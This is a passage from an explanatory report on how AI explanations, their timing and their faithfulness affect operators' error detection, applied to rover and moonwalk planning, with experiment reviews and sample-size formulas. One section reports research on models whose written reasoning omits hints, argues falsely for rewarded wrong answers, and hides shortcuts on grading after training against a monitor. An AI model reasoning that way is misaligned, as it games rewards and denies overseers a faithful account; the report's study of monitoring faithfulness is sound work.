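If the interface makes no recommendation, the operator can't accept one without checking it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested whether people then study the system's analysis more closely. Their 142 students each completed 60 uncrewed-vehicle missions with a recommendation and 60 without. One group saw no analysis, another saw the final scores for each vehicle, and a third also saw how the system had calculated those scores.

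The recommendations were right 82.5 percent of the time. Students chose the correct vehicle on 89 percent of missions with a recommendation and 85 percent of missions without one. They also made correct decisions about a second faster with a recommendation, and their workload did not differ significantly.

After each choice, students who had seen the analysis judged whether it was accurate. They were right 94 percent of the time without a recommendation and 93 percent with one. The difference was small but statistically significant, which suggests that they looked at the analysis slightly more closely when they had to choose for themselves. But they chose the correct vehicle less often without a recommendation.

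The paper also concludes that analysis improved choices only when it came with a recommendation, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Analysis significantly improved accuracy with a recommendation but not without one, yet a direct test found no significant difference between those two effects (p = 0.28).

The overall accuracy figures combine missions where the analysis was sound with missions where it had serious errors, so they do not show whether withholding the recommendation would protect people when the analysis is badly wrong. A student with no recommendation could still trust a faulty graph. For a rover route, withholding the recommendation would mean giving the driver a hazard map and having them plan the route, which would lose much of the time saved by automated planning.

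### Time pressure and competing tasks

Making operators wait or form their own judgement first is practical only if they have time. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each uncrewed-vehicle mission. With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and reported a heavier workload. A fuller display still improved accuracy, but it did not make up for having less time. According to *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, in an earlier experiment more transparency likewise did not offset the harm from having other tasks to do at the same time.

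*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed it more and did at least as well as the aid. That gain could come from deference alone, so higher overall accuracy doesn't show that time pressure improves checking.

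For a lunar flight controller with five minutes to review a plan, a 30-second wait would use a tenth of the time. During a moonwalk, the controller may also be following the astronauts' oxygen and battery levels. The team could do some of the checking beforehand, when it has time to agree on what terrain and which limits would rule out a route.

### Novices and experts

Reading an explanation can compete with the operator's main task. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people to build a house in the video game Minecraft with an AI partner that gathered materials. Each person built it once with no explanation of the partner's behaviour, once with a short phrase giving its current status, and once with a diagram of the rules it was following. The explanations stayed on screen while people played.

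The researchers divided the participants by how fast they had built the house alone. The 13 slower builders, called novices, finished sooner with the short phrase than with the diagram or no explanation. The 17 faster builders, called experts, took longer with explanations. They were also slower when the screen showed more of the partner's reasoning.

In a separate experiment, 48 people watched the game without playing. The diagram was the only explanation that significantly improved their predictions of what the partner would do, even though it was not the most helpful one when people were busy.

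These results are weak evidence about whether experts need explanations to catch errors. The researchers designed the partner to be helpful and measured building time, not whether people accepted bad advice. They also formed the two groups after seeing the data, and counted people as experts only because they built quickly in Minecraft. But the results support keeping explanations short during live work and letting experienced operators hide the rest. A rover planner with a whole shift to study a route would have less need to hide it.

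### Matching the timing to the decision

The best timing depends on how much time the operator has and how much harm a wrong plan could do.

| Decision | What to show, and when |
|---|---|
| Routine and easy to reverse | The recommendation and a short explanation at once, with more detail on request |
| Urgent | The recommendation at once, with the one or two independent checks most likely to expose a fault, and no forced wait |
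| Irreversible, with time to think | The raw evidence first, then the recommendation and explanation after the operator has marked the main hazards |

The rule for routine decisions has the most support. In the uncrewed-vehicle experiments, showing an explanation immediately generally saved time and helped people keep good plans. Showing detail only on request did not clearly raise or lower accuracy. The view that these results would carry over to experts on a real mission is still a judgement.

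The evidence shows that time pressure makes people less accurate in urgent decisions and that a fuller display does not solve the problem. None of these experiments compared explanation timings under severe time pressure, so the advice against a forced wait is an inference. The choice to show only one or two checks is also an inference, although the Minecraft results lend it some support.

The rule for irreversible decisions draws on the meal experiment, where over-reliance fell. The face-matching results are a reason to show independent evidence even when the operator and the system agree. Kokje and colleagues also suggest delaying advice in high-risk settings such as passport control, and showing it immediately where saving time matters more. But having drivers mark hazards before they see a route is an untested adaptation, and it may lead them to reject more good routes.

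Some decisions are both urgent and irreversible, such as rerouting astronauts around a new hazard. The controller could mark dangerous ground before the moonwalk begins, so that software can immediately compare any new route with those marks. The controller would then have made a first judgement without delaying the emergency decision, though researchers would have to test in simulation whether controllers catch more bad routes this way.

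## Making sure the explanation matches what the system did

An explanation can show an operator why the system chose a plan only if it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the recommendation. Suppose a planner sends a rover east around a crater because that route is shorter, but the screen gives loose sand on the western route as the reason. Even if the sand is there, the driver would wrongly expect the planner to switch to the western route if new images showed firm ground there.

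A plan can be bad even if its explanation is faithful. A faithful explanation of a bad route describes exactly how the planner arrived at it, so the driver can find the faulty step. An unfaithful explanation may conceal that step by giving a better-sounding reason.

### Where explanations come from

An interface can take an explanation from the planner's own calculation, estimate afterwards which inputs mattered, or have a language model write one.

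A trace of the calculation is usually the most faithful explanation. Crosscheck, for example, draws its explanations from runs of the scheduler. But a trace can be accurate and still leave out something important. It may show that the planner gave the eastern route 160 penalty points and the western route 200, but not that it never considered going south. A trace also repeats any errors in the input.

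Some systems, such as neural networks that interpret images, make millions of calculations that nobody can read as reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to estimate which parts of the input mattered. Researchers can delete or replace one part at a time and measure how much the output changes. They can also fit a simple model that imitates the original on inputs similar to a particular case, or use Shapley values, which average each part's contribution over many combinations of inputs.

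These estimates can look more exact than they are. A system might reject any route with a steep slope or loose sand, and find both on the western route. Deleting either one alone doesn't change the decision, because the other still rules the route out. A method that deletes one input at a time would therefore give both an importance of zero, although together they are the whole reason for the rejection. Shapley values would more fairly give each half the credit, but a driver might then think that resolving the doubt about the sand would solve half the problem.

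Prose from a language model is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but the least closely tied to the system's calculation. The model may write its reasons after giving an answer or write out its steps beforehand, called a chain of thought, but in both cases it generates the text rather than logging its calculations. Sun distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones, which people find coherent and easy to understand. A language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any route, including a bad one.

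### Right advice with wrong reasons

A wrong explanation can do harm even when the recommendation is right. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in which 160 people were asked to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Each person judged six pictures alone, then twelve with the help assigned to their group, then six more alone.

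The language model GPT-4o supplied the advice, and the researchers made sure that the advice was always right. For one group of 40, they had the model write explanations that fitted a different architectural style. These explanations pointed to features visible in the picture, so a quick look at the building would not expose the mismatch.

| Help with the twelve pictures | Right with help | Right afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
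|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People shown wrong explanations did significantly worse than people shown correct ones, by just under one picture in twelve, but not significantly worse than people who saw only the advice. Since the advice was always right, every mistake in these groups was under-reliance.

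The evidence of lasting harm is mixed. According to the paper's summary, wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone, but the group that saw them was not significantly less accurate later than any other group. The comparison with correct explanations came closest to significance (p = 0.085). The group that saw wrong explanations had also improved by about 11 percentage points since its first six pictures.

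However, people who had read wrong explanations gave significantly worse descriptions of how to tell the styles apart than people who had seen only the advice (p = 0.046). Their descriptions were not significantly worse than those of the other two groups. A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

So people could often pick the right style while holding faulty ideas about why it was right. Similarly, a rover driver who repeatedly read wrong reasons for good routes might learn a bad rule, such as that ripples of a certain shape are always firm, and apply it when the planner made a mistake. The experiment did not include wrong advice, so it cannot show how often that would happen.

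### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test whether a language model's reasoning is faithful by introducing something that influences its answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39 percent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often gave false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

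Both models are now old, and the test has critics. As Exame reports, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps even when they don't explicitly mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. The driver still needs to know when a model has copied a waypoint from an old plan in its files, even if the slope figures in the explanation also influenced the recommendation.

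Training can make the omissions worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for gaming the grading instead of solving the problem accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of such shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. Anyone who monitored only the wording would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, the number that went unmentioned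 increased from 112 to about 459.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the penalised run. The model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the penalised run. Google's policy, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training models directly against the software that monitors their reasoning. A mission team should be similarly careful about rewarding a planner for explanations that drivers like, because the explanations might then leave out doubts that still apply to the routes.

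Other training can make models more open. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Siegel and Turpin describe teaching models to acknowledge cues in the question that influenced them, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. The trained models almost always mentioned such cues, whereas standard models usually argued for the suggested answer without mentioning the professor.

There is also some evidence that models can seldom disguise their reasoning on purpose. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* covers a study that gave more than 13 models instructions about their reasoning, such as to work through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most models complied less than 10 percent of the time. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the study did not cover, has much stronger control. Even a model that cannot disguise its reasoning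 can still leave out a cause of its answer.

Seeing a system's full reasoning does not always help a reviewer. Exame describes a simulation in which the UK AI Security Institute had one model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look for violations in records of another model's actions. It missed 19 percent of them when it saw only the actions and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has published the number of records or explained why it missed more with the reasoning, and the reviewer was a model, not a person. Other researchers have found cases where the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not, but a mission team can't assume that adding a planner's reasoning will make its review safer.

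### Written reasons compared with a plain recommendation

Business and technology publications reported in 2026 that people may make better decisions when an AI recommendation comes without written reasons. Two of these reports, Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* and iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, cover the same field experiment by researchers affiliated with Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington.

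In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations and made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject them. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation, and the rest also saw its written rationale. The researchers judged the decisions against those of four human experts.

Evaluators with either kind of AI help did better than those who worked alone. Those who also saw a rationale did no better than those who saw only the recommendation, but this does not show that plain recommendations are better. Evaluators with AI help were also 19 percent more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. According to iStart, the written reasons can suppress "productive overrides", in which a person rightly goes against a flawed recommendation. The experts' verdict is an imperfect standard, because an idea they rejected might have succeeded.

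Other experiments have found much the same pattern:

- Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict either someone's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Adding a language model's written explanation did not significantly change accuracy, whether the wording was neutral or extremely persuasive. It did make people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong.
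- Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, studied 257 medical students. Explanations raised their diagnostic accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

It now seems less certain that people catch more of an AI's mistakes when they are shown its estimated probability than when they are shown a language model's explanation. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that in an August 2026 revision of the paper that presented this finding, the differences between the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

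Explanations may also draw people's eyes away from the plan. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found through eye tracking that people who received explanations looked more at these and less at the shift plan. They welcomed the explanations but accepted about as many recommendations as before. For a rover route, this is a reason to put each explanation on the map, at the place it concerns, rather than in a separate panel.

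*Unveiling the hidden layer*, a paper by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues in *Decision Support Systems*, looks at why explanations might backfire. The researchers asked 200 people to judge whether cars were worth more than $15,000. People gave an answer, saw the answer of an AI that was right only half the time, and could then change theirs. About half of them also saw an estimate, based on Shapley values, of how much each feature of the car had influenced the AI.

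The researchers counted how often people abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. They also asked people how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how responsible it was for the outcome. When they held competence and responsibility constant, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer of these bad switches. But those people also tended to find it more competent and more responsible, and both of those views went with more bad switches. In the paper's statistical model, the three effects add up as follows:

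$$-0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173$$

The total is positive, so people who found the AI more transparent made more bad switches overall. But the study varied only whether people saw an explanation, not how transparent they found the AI. The correlation between seeing an explanation and making bad switches was 0.105, below the threshold of about 0.14 for statistical significance with 200 people. The paper therefore offers a believable account of how explanations could increase over-reliance, but it does not show that these explanations did.

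Matschak and colleagues suggest warning people that an explanation may be imprecise and reminding them that the final decision is theirs. They tested neither message, and general reminders to be careful had little effect in the uncrewed-vehicle experiments.

### A moonwalk adviser with traceable sources

An interface can keep the readable prose and tie it to records that the operator can open. Li and Whittle (2025), in *Toward an Earth-Independent System for EVA Mission Planning*, propose an adviser called RASAGE for astronauts on moonwalks, to work even when Mission Control is out of reach. It would handle a request for a new route in four steps:

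1. A search program finds relevant passages in a library of NASA handbooks, flight rules and past conversations between astronauts and the ground. Each passage carries its source, section and page.
2. A small language model calls separate programs, including one that plans a path and one that estimates how hard the astronaut will have to work in low gravity.
3. The system compares the results with safety limits and mission rules, and revises the plan if necessary.
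4. The language model writes a short recommendation that cites the rules and results it used. The system logs every step.

Operators could trace the sources and numbers in such an explanation, even though a language model wrote the sentences around them. For example, an astronaut who doubted the oxygen estimate could see the inputs and output of the model of physical effort.

The log would not show why the language model gave more weight to one result than another. A citation can also be real but not support the sentence it follows. For a plan that relies on a rover, the adviser might cite a rule about returning on foot. And if the search misses the rule that forbids the plan, the log will not show that anything is missing.

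Li and Whittle plan to test the adviser in simulated moonwalks based on Apollo 14, whose astronauts turned back about 40 metres short of a crater rim because they were tired and could not tell where they were. They plan to measure errors and workload in trials with and without the adviser, but the paper has no results from users yet. They also hope that users will be able to say why the adviser chose a plan. That alone would not show that the explanation was faithful, because users could repeat the explanation even if it was false.

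### Checks to run on an explanation

Software can do much of this checking before the operator reads the explanation. It can start by linking each factual claim to the data behind it. If an explanation gives a maximum slope of 18 degrees, clicking that claim should open the slope profile at the steepest point. The interface should mark any claim that has no link. Someone still has to judge whether the source supports the claim, but a link makes that much quicker.

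Ordinary software, not the language model, should also recompute every number in the text. Suppose a moonwalk adviser writes that the walk back will take 45 minutes and leave 30 minutes of oxygen in reserve. The log gives a path of 2,400 metres, a walking speed of 40 metres a minute and 75 minutes of oxygen:

$$\frac{2400}{40} = 60 \text{ minutes}, \qquad 75 - 60 = 15 \text{ minutes}$$

The real reserve is half of what the adviser wrote, so the interface should block or correct the adviser's sentence. This check would not reveal that 40 metres a minute is too fast for soft ground, so the interface should also show the assumed speed beside the result.

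A harder check is to change an input and run the system again. If the explanation gives sand as the reason for avoiding the western route, a tester can remove the sand from a copy of the map. Language models may answer differently each time, so one run is not enough. If the system recommends the eastern route in 18 of 20 runs with the sand and 17 of 20 without it, the sand on its own made little difference. It could still be part of the reason if a steep slope also rules out the western route, so the tester should also remove the slope, first alone and then together with the sand.

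The tester should also change things the explanation does not mention, such as the order of the candidate routes or a colleague's note in favour of going east. If one of these edits changes the recommended route but not the explanation, the explanation has left out a cause. Repeated runs take time, so a team would do most of this testing before the mission and save a few quick tests for important decisions.

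None of these checks would reveal relevant data that never reached the system. A planner can't be relied on to list images it never received, so the interface has to find them another way, such as by comparing the mission's catalogue of images for the area with the log of files sent to the planner. At Perseverance's sand corridor, that comparison would have turned up the ground-level images that Claude had not seen. A full list of unused files would be too long to read, so the interface should start with any images of the route that are newer or sharper than the ones the planner used.

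## Testing whether the team makes fewer errors

Checks like these can show that an explanation is faithful, but not that operators reject more bad plans after reading it. To find that out, a mission team has to give operators a mix of good and bad plans, with and without the explanation, and count their mistakes.

### Four conditions to compare

| Condition | What it tells the tester |
|---|---|
| Operator alone, with the usual maps and data | How often people choose well without the system |
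| System alone | How often its recommendations are right |
| Operator with the recommendation | What the recommendation adds |
| Operator with the recommendation and its explanation | What the explanation adds |

Comparing the last two rows tests the effect of the explanation. The first two rows show whether the operator and the system do better together than either does alone. The tester can score the system alone without participants, because the tester already knows which recommendations are wrong.

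The version without an explanation should be the interface that operators would otherwise use. If it showed only a plan, like the simplest display in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, almost any explanation would seem helpful by comparison.

The first study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* revealed the help in several stages to separate the effect of the AI's prediction from that of its explanation. This design needs fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison. But someone who has already answered alone may judge the advice more critically, as in the meal experiment. If the real interface will show everything at once, the test should too.

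Operators can also use both displays, on different plans. In one experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, the researchers prepared three sets of 50 missions, similar in difficulty and kinds of error, and rotated which set went with which display so that an easier set would not make one display look better.

In the second experiment, the fuller display made no difference to hit rates in the first block of missions, but by the third block, students using it had a higher hit rate than those using the basic one. A short test with untrained people could therefore miss a benefit that trained operators would get.

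### Seeding realistic errors

Routes in the mission's archive that drivers rejected or changed are good material for seeded errors. Testers can also create a fault by removing an image from the planner's inputs, changing a slip estimate or leaving out one of the scientists' goals, then rerunning the planner. The planner should also produce the explanation from the faulty inputs, because testers who write it by hand may leave clues that a real explanation would not contain.

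The Western Australia researchers made the Recommender's bar graphs reflect each of its faults in this way. A rover test would also need some harmless faults, as theirs had, or drivers could score well by rejecting any route with a visible flaw.

Experts who are not taking part in the test should agree beforehand on which plans are bad and which changes would fix them. Their agreed fixes also determine how to score an altered plan. For example, if the fault is a waypoint in loose sand, moving that waypoint onto rock counts as a correct rejection, but moving a different waypoint does not.

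### How many wrong recommendations a test needs

Suppose operators reject 72 percent of wrong plans with the current display, and the team hopes that a new one will raise this to 82 percent. The team wants an 80 percent chance of detecting such an improvement, using the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of wrong plans that people must judge with each display:

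$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two correct rejection rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen threshold and chance of detection. With these figures,

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.72 \times 0.28 + 0.82 \times 0.18}{0.10^2} \approx 274$$

Rounding up to leave a margin gives about 280 wrong plans per display. If the system is wrong 5 percent of the time, operators would have to judge 5,600 plans with each display to see 280 wrong ones. If testers seed errors so that a quarter of the plans are wrong, 1,120 plans per display are enough.

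Smaller improvements take far more data to detect. To detect a rise from 72 to 73 percent, the difference Tatasciore and colleagues observed, a study would need about 31,000 wrong plans per display.

The formula assumes that every judgement is independent. In practice, a careful person tends to be careful every time, so 20 judgements from one person are less informative than one judgement from each of 20 people. If m is the number of wrong plans each person judges and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgements, the required number grows by a factor of

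$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

The table assumes a correlation of 0.1 and gives each person only one of the two displays.

| Wrong plans per person | Judgements of wrong plans needed per display | People needed per display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 280 |
| 5 | 392 | 79 |
| 20 | 812 | 41 |

This is a serious problem for a mission with few operators, such as VIPER with its planned team of ten drivers. Even if ten drivers per display judged thousands of wrong plans, the correlation means their judgements would provide no more information than 100 independent ones.

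The solution is to have every driver use both displays, so that differences between drivers mostly cancel out. Ten drivers could then reach 280 wrong plans per display by judging 28 each, if the new display helps them all by about the same amount. If a quarter of the plans are wrong, each driver would judge 224 plans across both displays. At five minutes a plan, that is almost 19 hours, which could fit into a long training programme.

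The wrong plans also need to differ from one another. If 280 people judged the same faulty route, the test would show how well people catch that one fault but very little about how well they catch other faults.

A test seeded with errors so that a quarter of the plans are wrong may overstate how many errors operators would catch on a mission. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people caught a larger share of the wrong plans when the aid was less reliable. A sensible compromise is to use frequent errors to compare displays, then run fewer sessions at a realistic error rate to see whether performance drops.

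### Trust ratings and agreement rates

Operators' trust ratings can be misleading, though they are much easier to collect than error rates. In the same experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, the fuller display cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds, lowered workload ratings from 57.6 to 53.0, and protected against under-reliance. Trust ratings did not change, so a team that relied on them would have missed these benefits.

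People trusted the more reliable aid more, but those with the fuller display caught a smaller share of its wrong plans. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* also cites evidence that people's trust in automation may not predict how well they detect its failures.

Agreement rates have a different weakness, because they include cases where the operator would have made the same choice anyway. Suppose a driver agrees with the system on 85 of 100 routes, but had already favoured the same route in 70 of those cases. The recommendation could have changed the driver's mind only in the other 30, and the driver followed it in 15 of them. An agreement rate of 85 percent greatly overstates the system's influence. It also doesn't show how many of the accepted routes were good.

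*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews this field. Its search returned 729 results, but only 22 studies met the criteria, which included objective measures of whether people relied on AI appropriately. The review excluded several others because they measured only accuracy, agreement or how often people switched to the AI's answer. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices.

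Time and workload are worth recording, but they are hard to interpret without error rates. A faster decision may mean that the display made checking easier, or that the operator checked less.

### A gain that came from agreeing more often

Overall accuracy can also mislead, though it seems a safer measure than trust or agreement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were overpriced. All had experience buying or assessing used cars, but none did so professionally. Three independent experts decided the right answers.

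The advice came from GPT-5.1, which judged each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Everyone saw the overall verdict. Some also saw the two separate verdicts, some a written explanation, and some both. Each person judged 16 cars, and the AI was right 75 percent of the time.

| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
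|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts added | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Explanation added | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Both added | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Correct decisions rose by five percentage points from the first row to the last. The researchers call this a rise in appropriate reliance because they define appropriate reliance as making the correct final decision. But people mainly became more willing to agree with an AI that was usually right. Calculated from these rates, d′ (how well people distinguished correct AI recommendations from incorrect ones) rose only from about 0.31 to 0.38, while c (their bias toward agreeing or disagreeing, with negative values meaning agreement) moved from −0.31 to −0.56.

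All four groups made fewer correct decisions than they would have by accepting every recommendation, since the AI alone was right 75 percent of the time. No group worked without advice, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the AI helped people do better than they would have on their own.

When the AI's separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8 to 80.0 percent but also cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 percent. Agreement was no guide to accuracy, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

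People may have treated the two verdicts as independent confirmation, although both came from the same model. A mission interface could create the same impression if it shows one green tick from a program that checks a route for slopes and another from a program that checks it for sand, when both programs used the same orbital images. The display should show which checks share data or software.

This experiment was also small for measuring correct rejections. Each group made about 240 judgements of wrong advice, fewer than the 280 in the earlier example, and the full set of cars included only 16 that the AI had misjudged. The four groups did not differ significantly in how they handled wrong advice (p = 0.218), but when the researchers pooled the groups, showing the separate verdicts significantly reduced correct rejections (p = 0.040).

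Whether the five-point gain is worth having depends on the cost of each error. Let w be the share of recommendations that are wrong, H the hit rate and R the correct rejection rate. If accepting a wrong plan is K times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the average harm per recommendation is

$$(1 - w)(1 - H) + K \times w(1 - R)$$

With a quarter of the advice wrong, the fullest display led people to reject right advice about seven fewer times per 100 decisions and to accept wrong advice two more times. The display would therefore do more harm than good if accepting wrong advice were more than about three and a half times as bad as rejecting right advice.

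The formula also lets a team adjust the results of a seeded test for a mission's real error rate. If advice were wrong only 5 percent of the time, and people accepted and rejected it at the same rates as before, the break-even point would rise to about 22. Losing a rover would be far worse than wasting 22 sols, though many bad routes would not lead to that loss. The team should set K before seeing the results, or it may be tempted to choose a value that favours the new display.

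### Relying too much or choosing badly

Even with separate error rates, a team may not know what to fix. Operators might accept too many recommendations overall, or accept a sensible number but choose the wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate these problems.

The method measures how often a person follows the AI, counting only cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. It then compares the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same evidence and weighs it perfectly. In an invented example, a driver and a route planner disagree about 100 choices between two routes, and each time either the driver or the planner is right.

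| What the evidence suggests | Cases | System right | Driver right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is probably right | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| The driver is probably right | 50 | 15 | 35 |

The method compares four scores:

- The baseline is 60, the score from always following the system. Always following the driver would score only 40.
- The benchmark is 80, the score from following the system in the first row and the driver in the second.
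- The real driver accepts 70 recommendations, 40 from the first row and 30 from the second. If these are typical of their rows, the driver is right 60 times.
- An ideal decision-maker who also had to accept 70 would take all 50 in the first row and 20 in the second, and would be right 72 times.

The driver falls 20 short of the benchmark. Eight of those come from accepting too many recommendations, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 12 come from accepting the wrong ones, which they call discrimination loss. The method then divides each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, also 20 here, to give 0.4 and 0.6.

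In this example, the driver mainly needs better evidence about which recommendations to accept. A warning to trust the system less would address the smaller problem.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the law-school questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. People accepted the AI's answers more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from misjudging which answers to accept, and none of the explanations significantly reduced that loss. The result supports designing explanations that show where a system is likely to fail, rather than ones that aim to raise or lower trust in general.

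The method can also show that an experiment had little chance of success. In a study by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at the task. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained only slightly from using the people's judgments in addition to the AI's. A team that tests an explanation on such a task may wrongly conclude that the explanation failed.

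The benchmark is hard to estimate because hardly any two hotel reviews or rover routes are the same, so an experiment has few repeated cases that show how reliable each kind of evidence is. If the analysis treats every case as unique, the ideal decision-maker can "learn" the right answer to each one from the results. This sets the benchmark higher than anyone could reach and exaggerates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions held.

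The method also requires operators to give their own answer before they see the recommendation, which may change how much they rely on it. A team could instead collect those answers in a separate session some weeks earlier, using the same plans in a different order.

### Whether long tests encourage over-reliance

Participants in these experiments often make dozens of similar decisions in a row and may get tired or bored, so the tests themselves could cause some of the over-reliance found in the research. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues looked for this effect by having 47 people match 50 short biographies to professions. Each block of five biographies included one wrong AI suggestion.

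Over-reliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. People also spent less time on each biography as they went on. This happened among people who did everything in one sitting, with or without explanations, and among those who saw explanations in ten short sessions. In the short sessions without explanations, over-reliance fell slightly.

The short sessions did not reduce over-reliance in general, as they should have if tiredness were the main cause. But they may not have been restful, since participants received links through WhatsApp at least an hour apart and some complained about the number of sessions. With so few people, Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the long series caused the rise or people come to trust an AI more as they use it.

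A mission test can guard against both possibilities by spreading the seeded errors evenly through the test and plotting correct rejections over time. It should also match the pace of the real job. A Mars planner may review one route in a shift, so testing 50 routes in an afternoon would be unrealistic. If people catch fewer errors late in the test, the team could run the next one over several days to see whether the decline disappears.

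### What the pooled studies found

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* still provides the best pooled evidence on correct rejections, from an analysis of six Western Australia experiments. Operators had more hits with the fuller display, but no reliable gain in correct rejections. Their sensitivity and their tendency to agree also rose. The analysis gave more weight to experiments with more precise results and allowed the true effect to vary between experiments.

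The researchers included their two latest experiments, which had not shown the expected overall benefit, so the pooled result does not come only from successful experiments. However, the same laboratory ran all six experiments, using the same or a very similar task. The result provides little information about displays that bring in independent evidence, such as the conditions shown in the landing experiments.

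Broader reviews differ on whether transparency helps. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues concluded that it does, and that a well-designed display should provide the benefit without adding mental workload. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled the results of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

The disagreement may come partly from the methods. A narrative review can describe a pattern across different experiments, but a meta-analysis has to convert their results to a common measure, and ten studies leave a lot of uncertainty. "Task performance" also combines different outcomes. A display that improves hits and leaves correct rejections unchanged could look successful or useless, depending on how often the system in each experiment was wrong.

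Raees and Papangelis found no consensus in research on AI advice either. Seven studies in their review reported that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five reported that an intervention reduced it, and six found no clear effect. These counts give a small experiment the same weight as a large one. The interventions also varied too much for the counts to show whether explanations in particular help.

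Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and, as Mishra and colleagues report, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found that AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

These findings are compatible. If people are right 70 percent of the time alone, an AI is right 90 percent of the time, and the two together are right 85 percent of the time, people do better with the AI, but the team still does worse than the AI alone. That might be acceptable on a mission if the people prevent the AI's most dangerous mistakes, which is another reason to weight errors by their severity.

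A more recent result suggests that some explanation could come before the task. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested an imperfect aid for avoiding ship collisions. Participants followed the aid more and performed better when they were told beforehand which features of the situation it used. Showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation did not help. Because performance improved through greater compliance, the result does not show that people caught more of the aid's mistakes.

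### What NASA and EASA require

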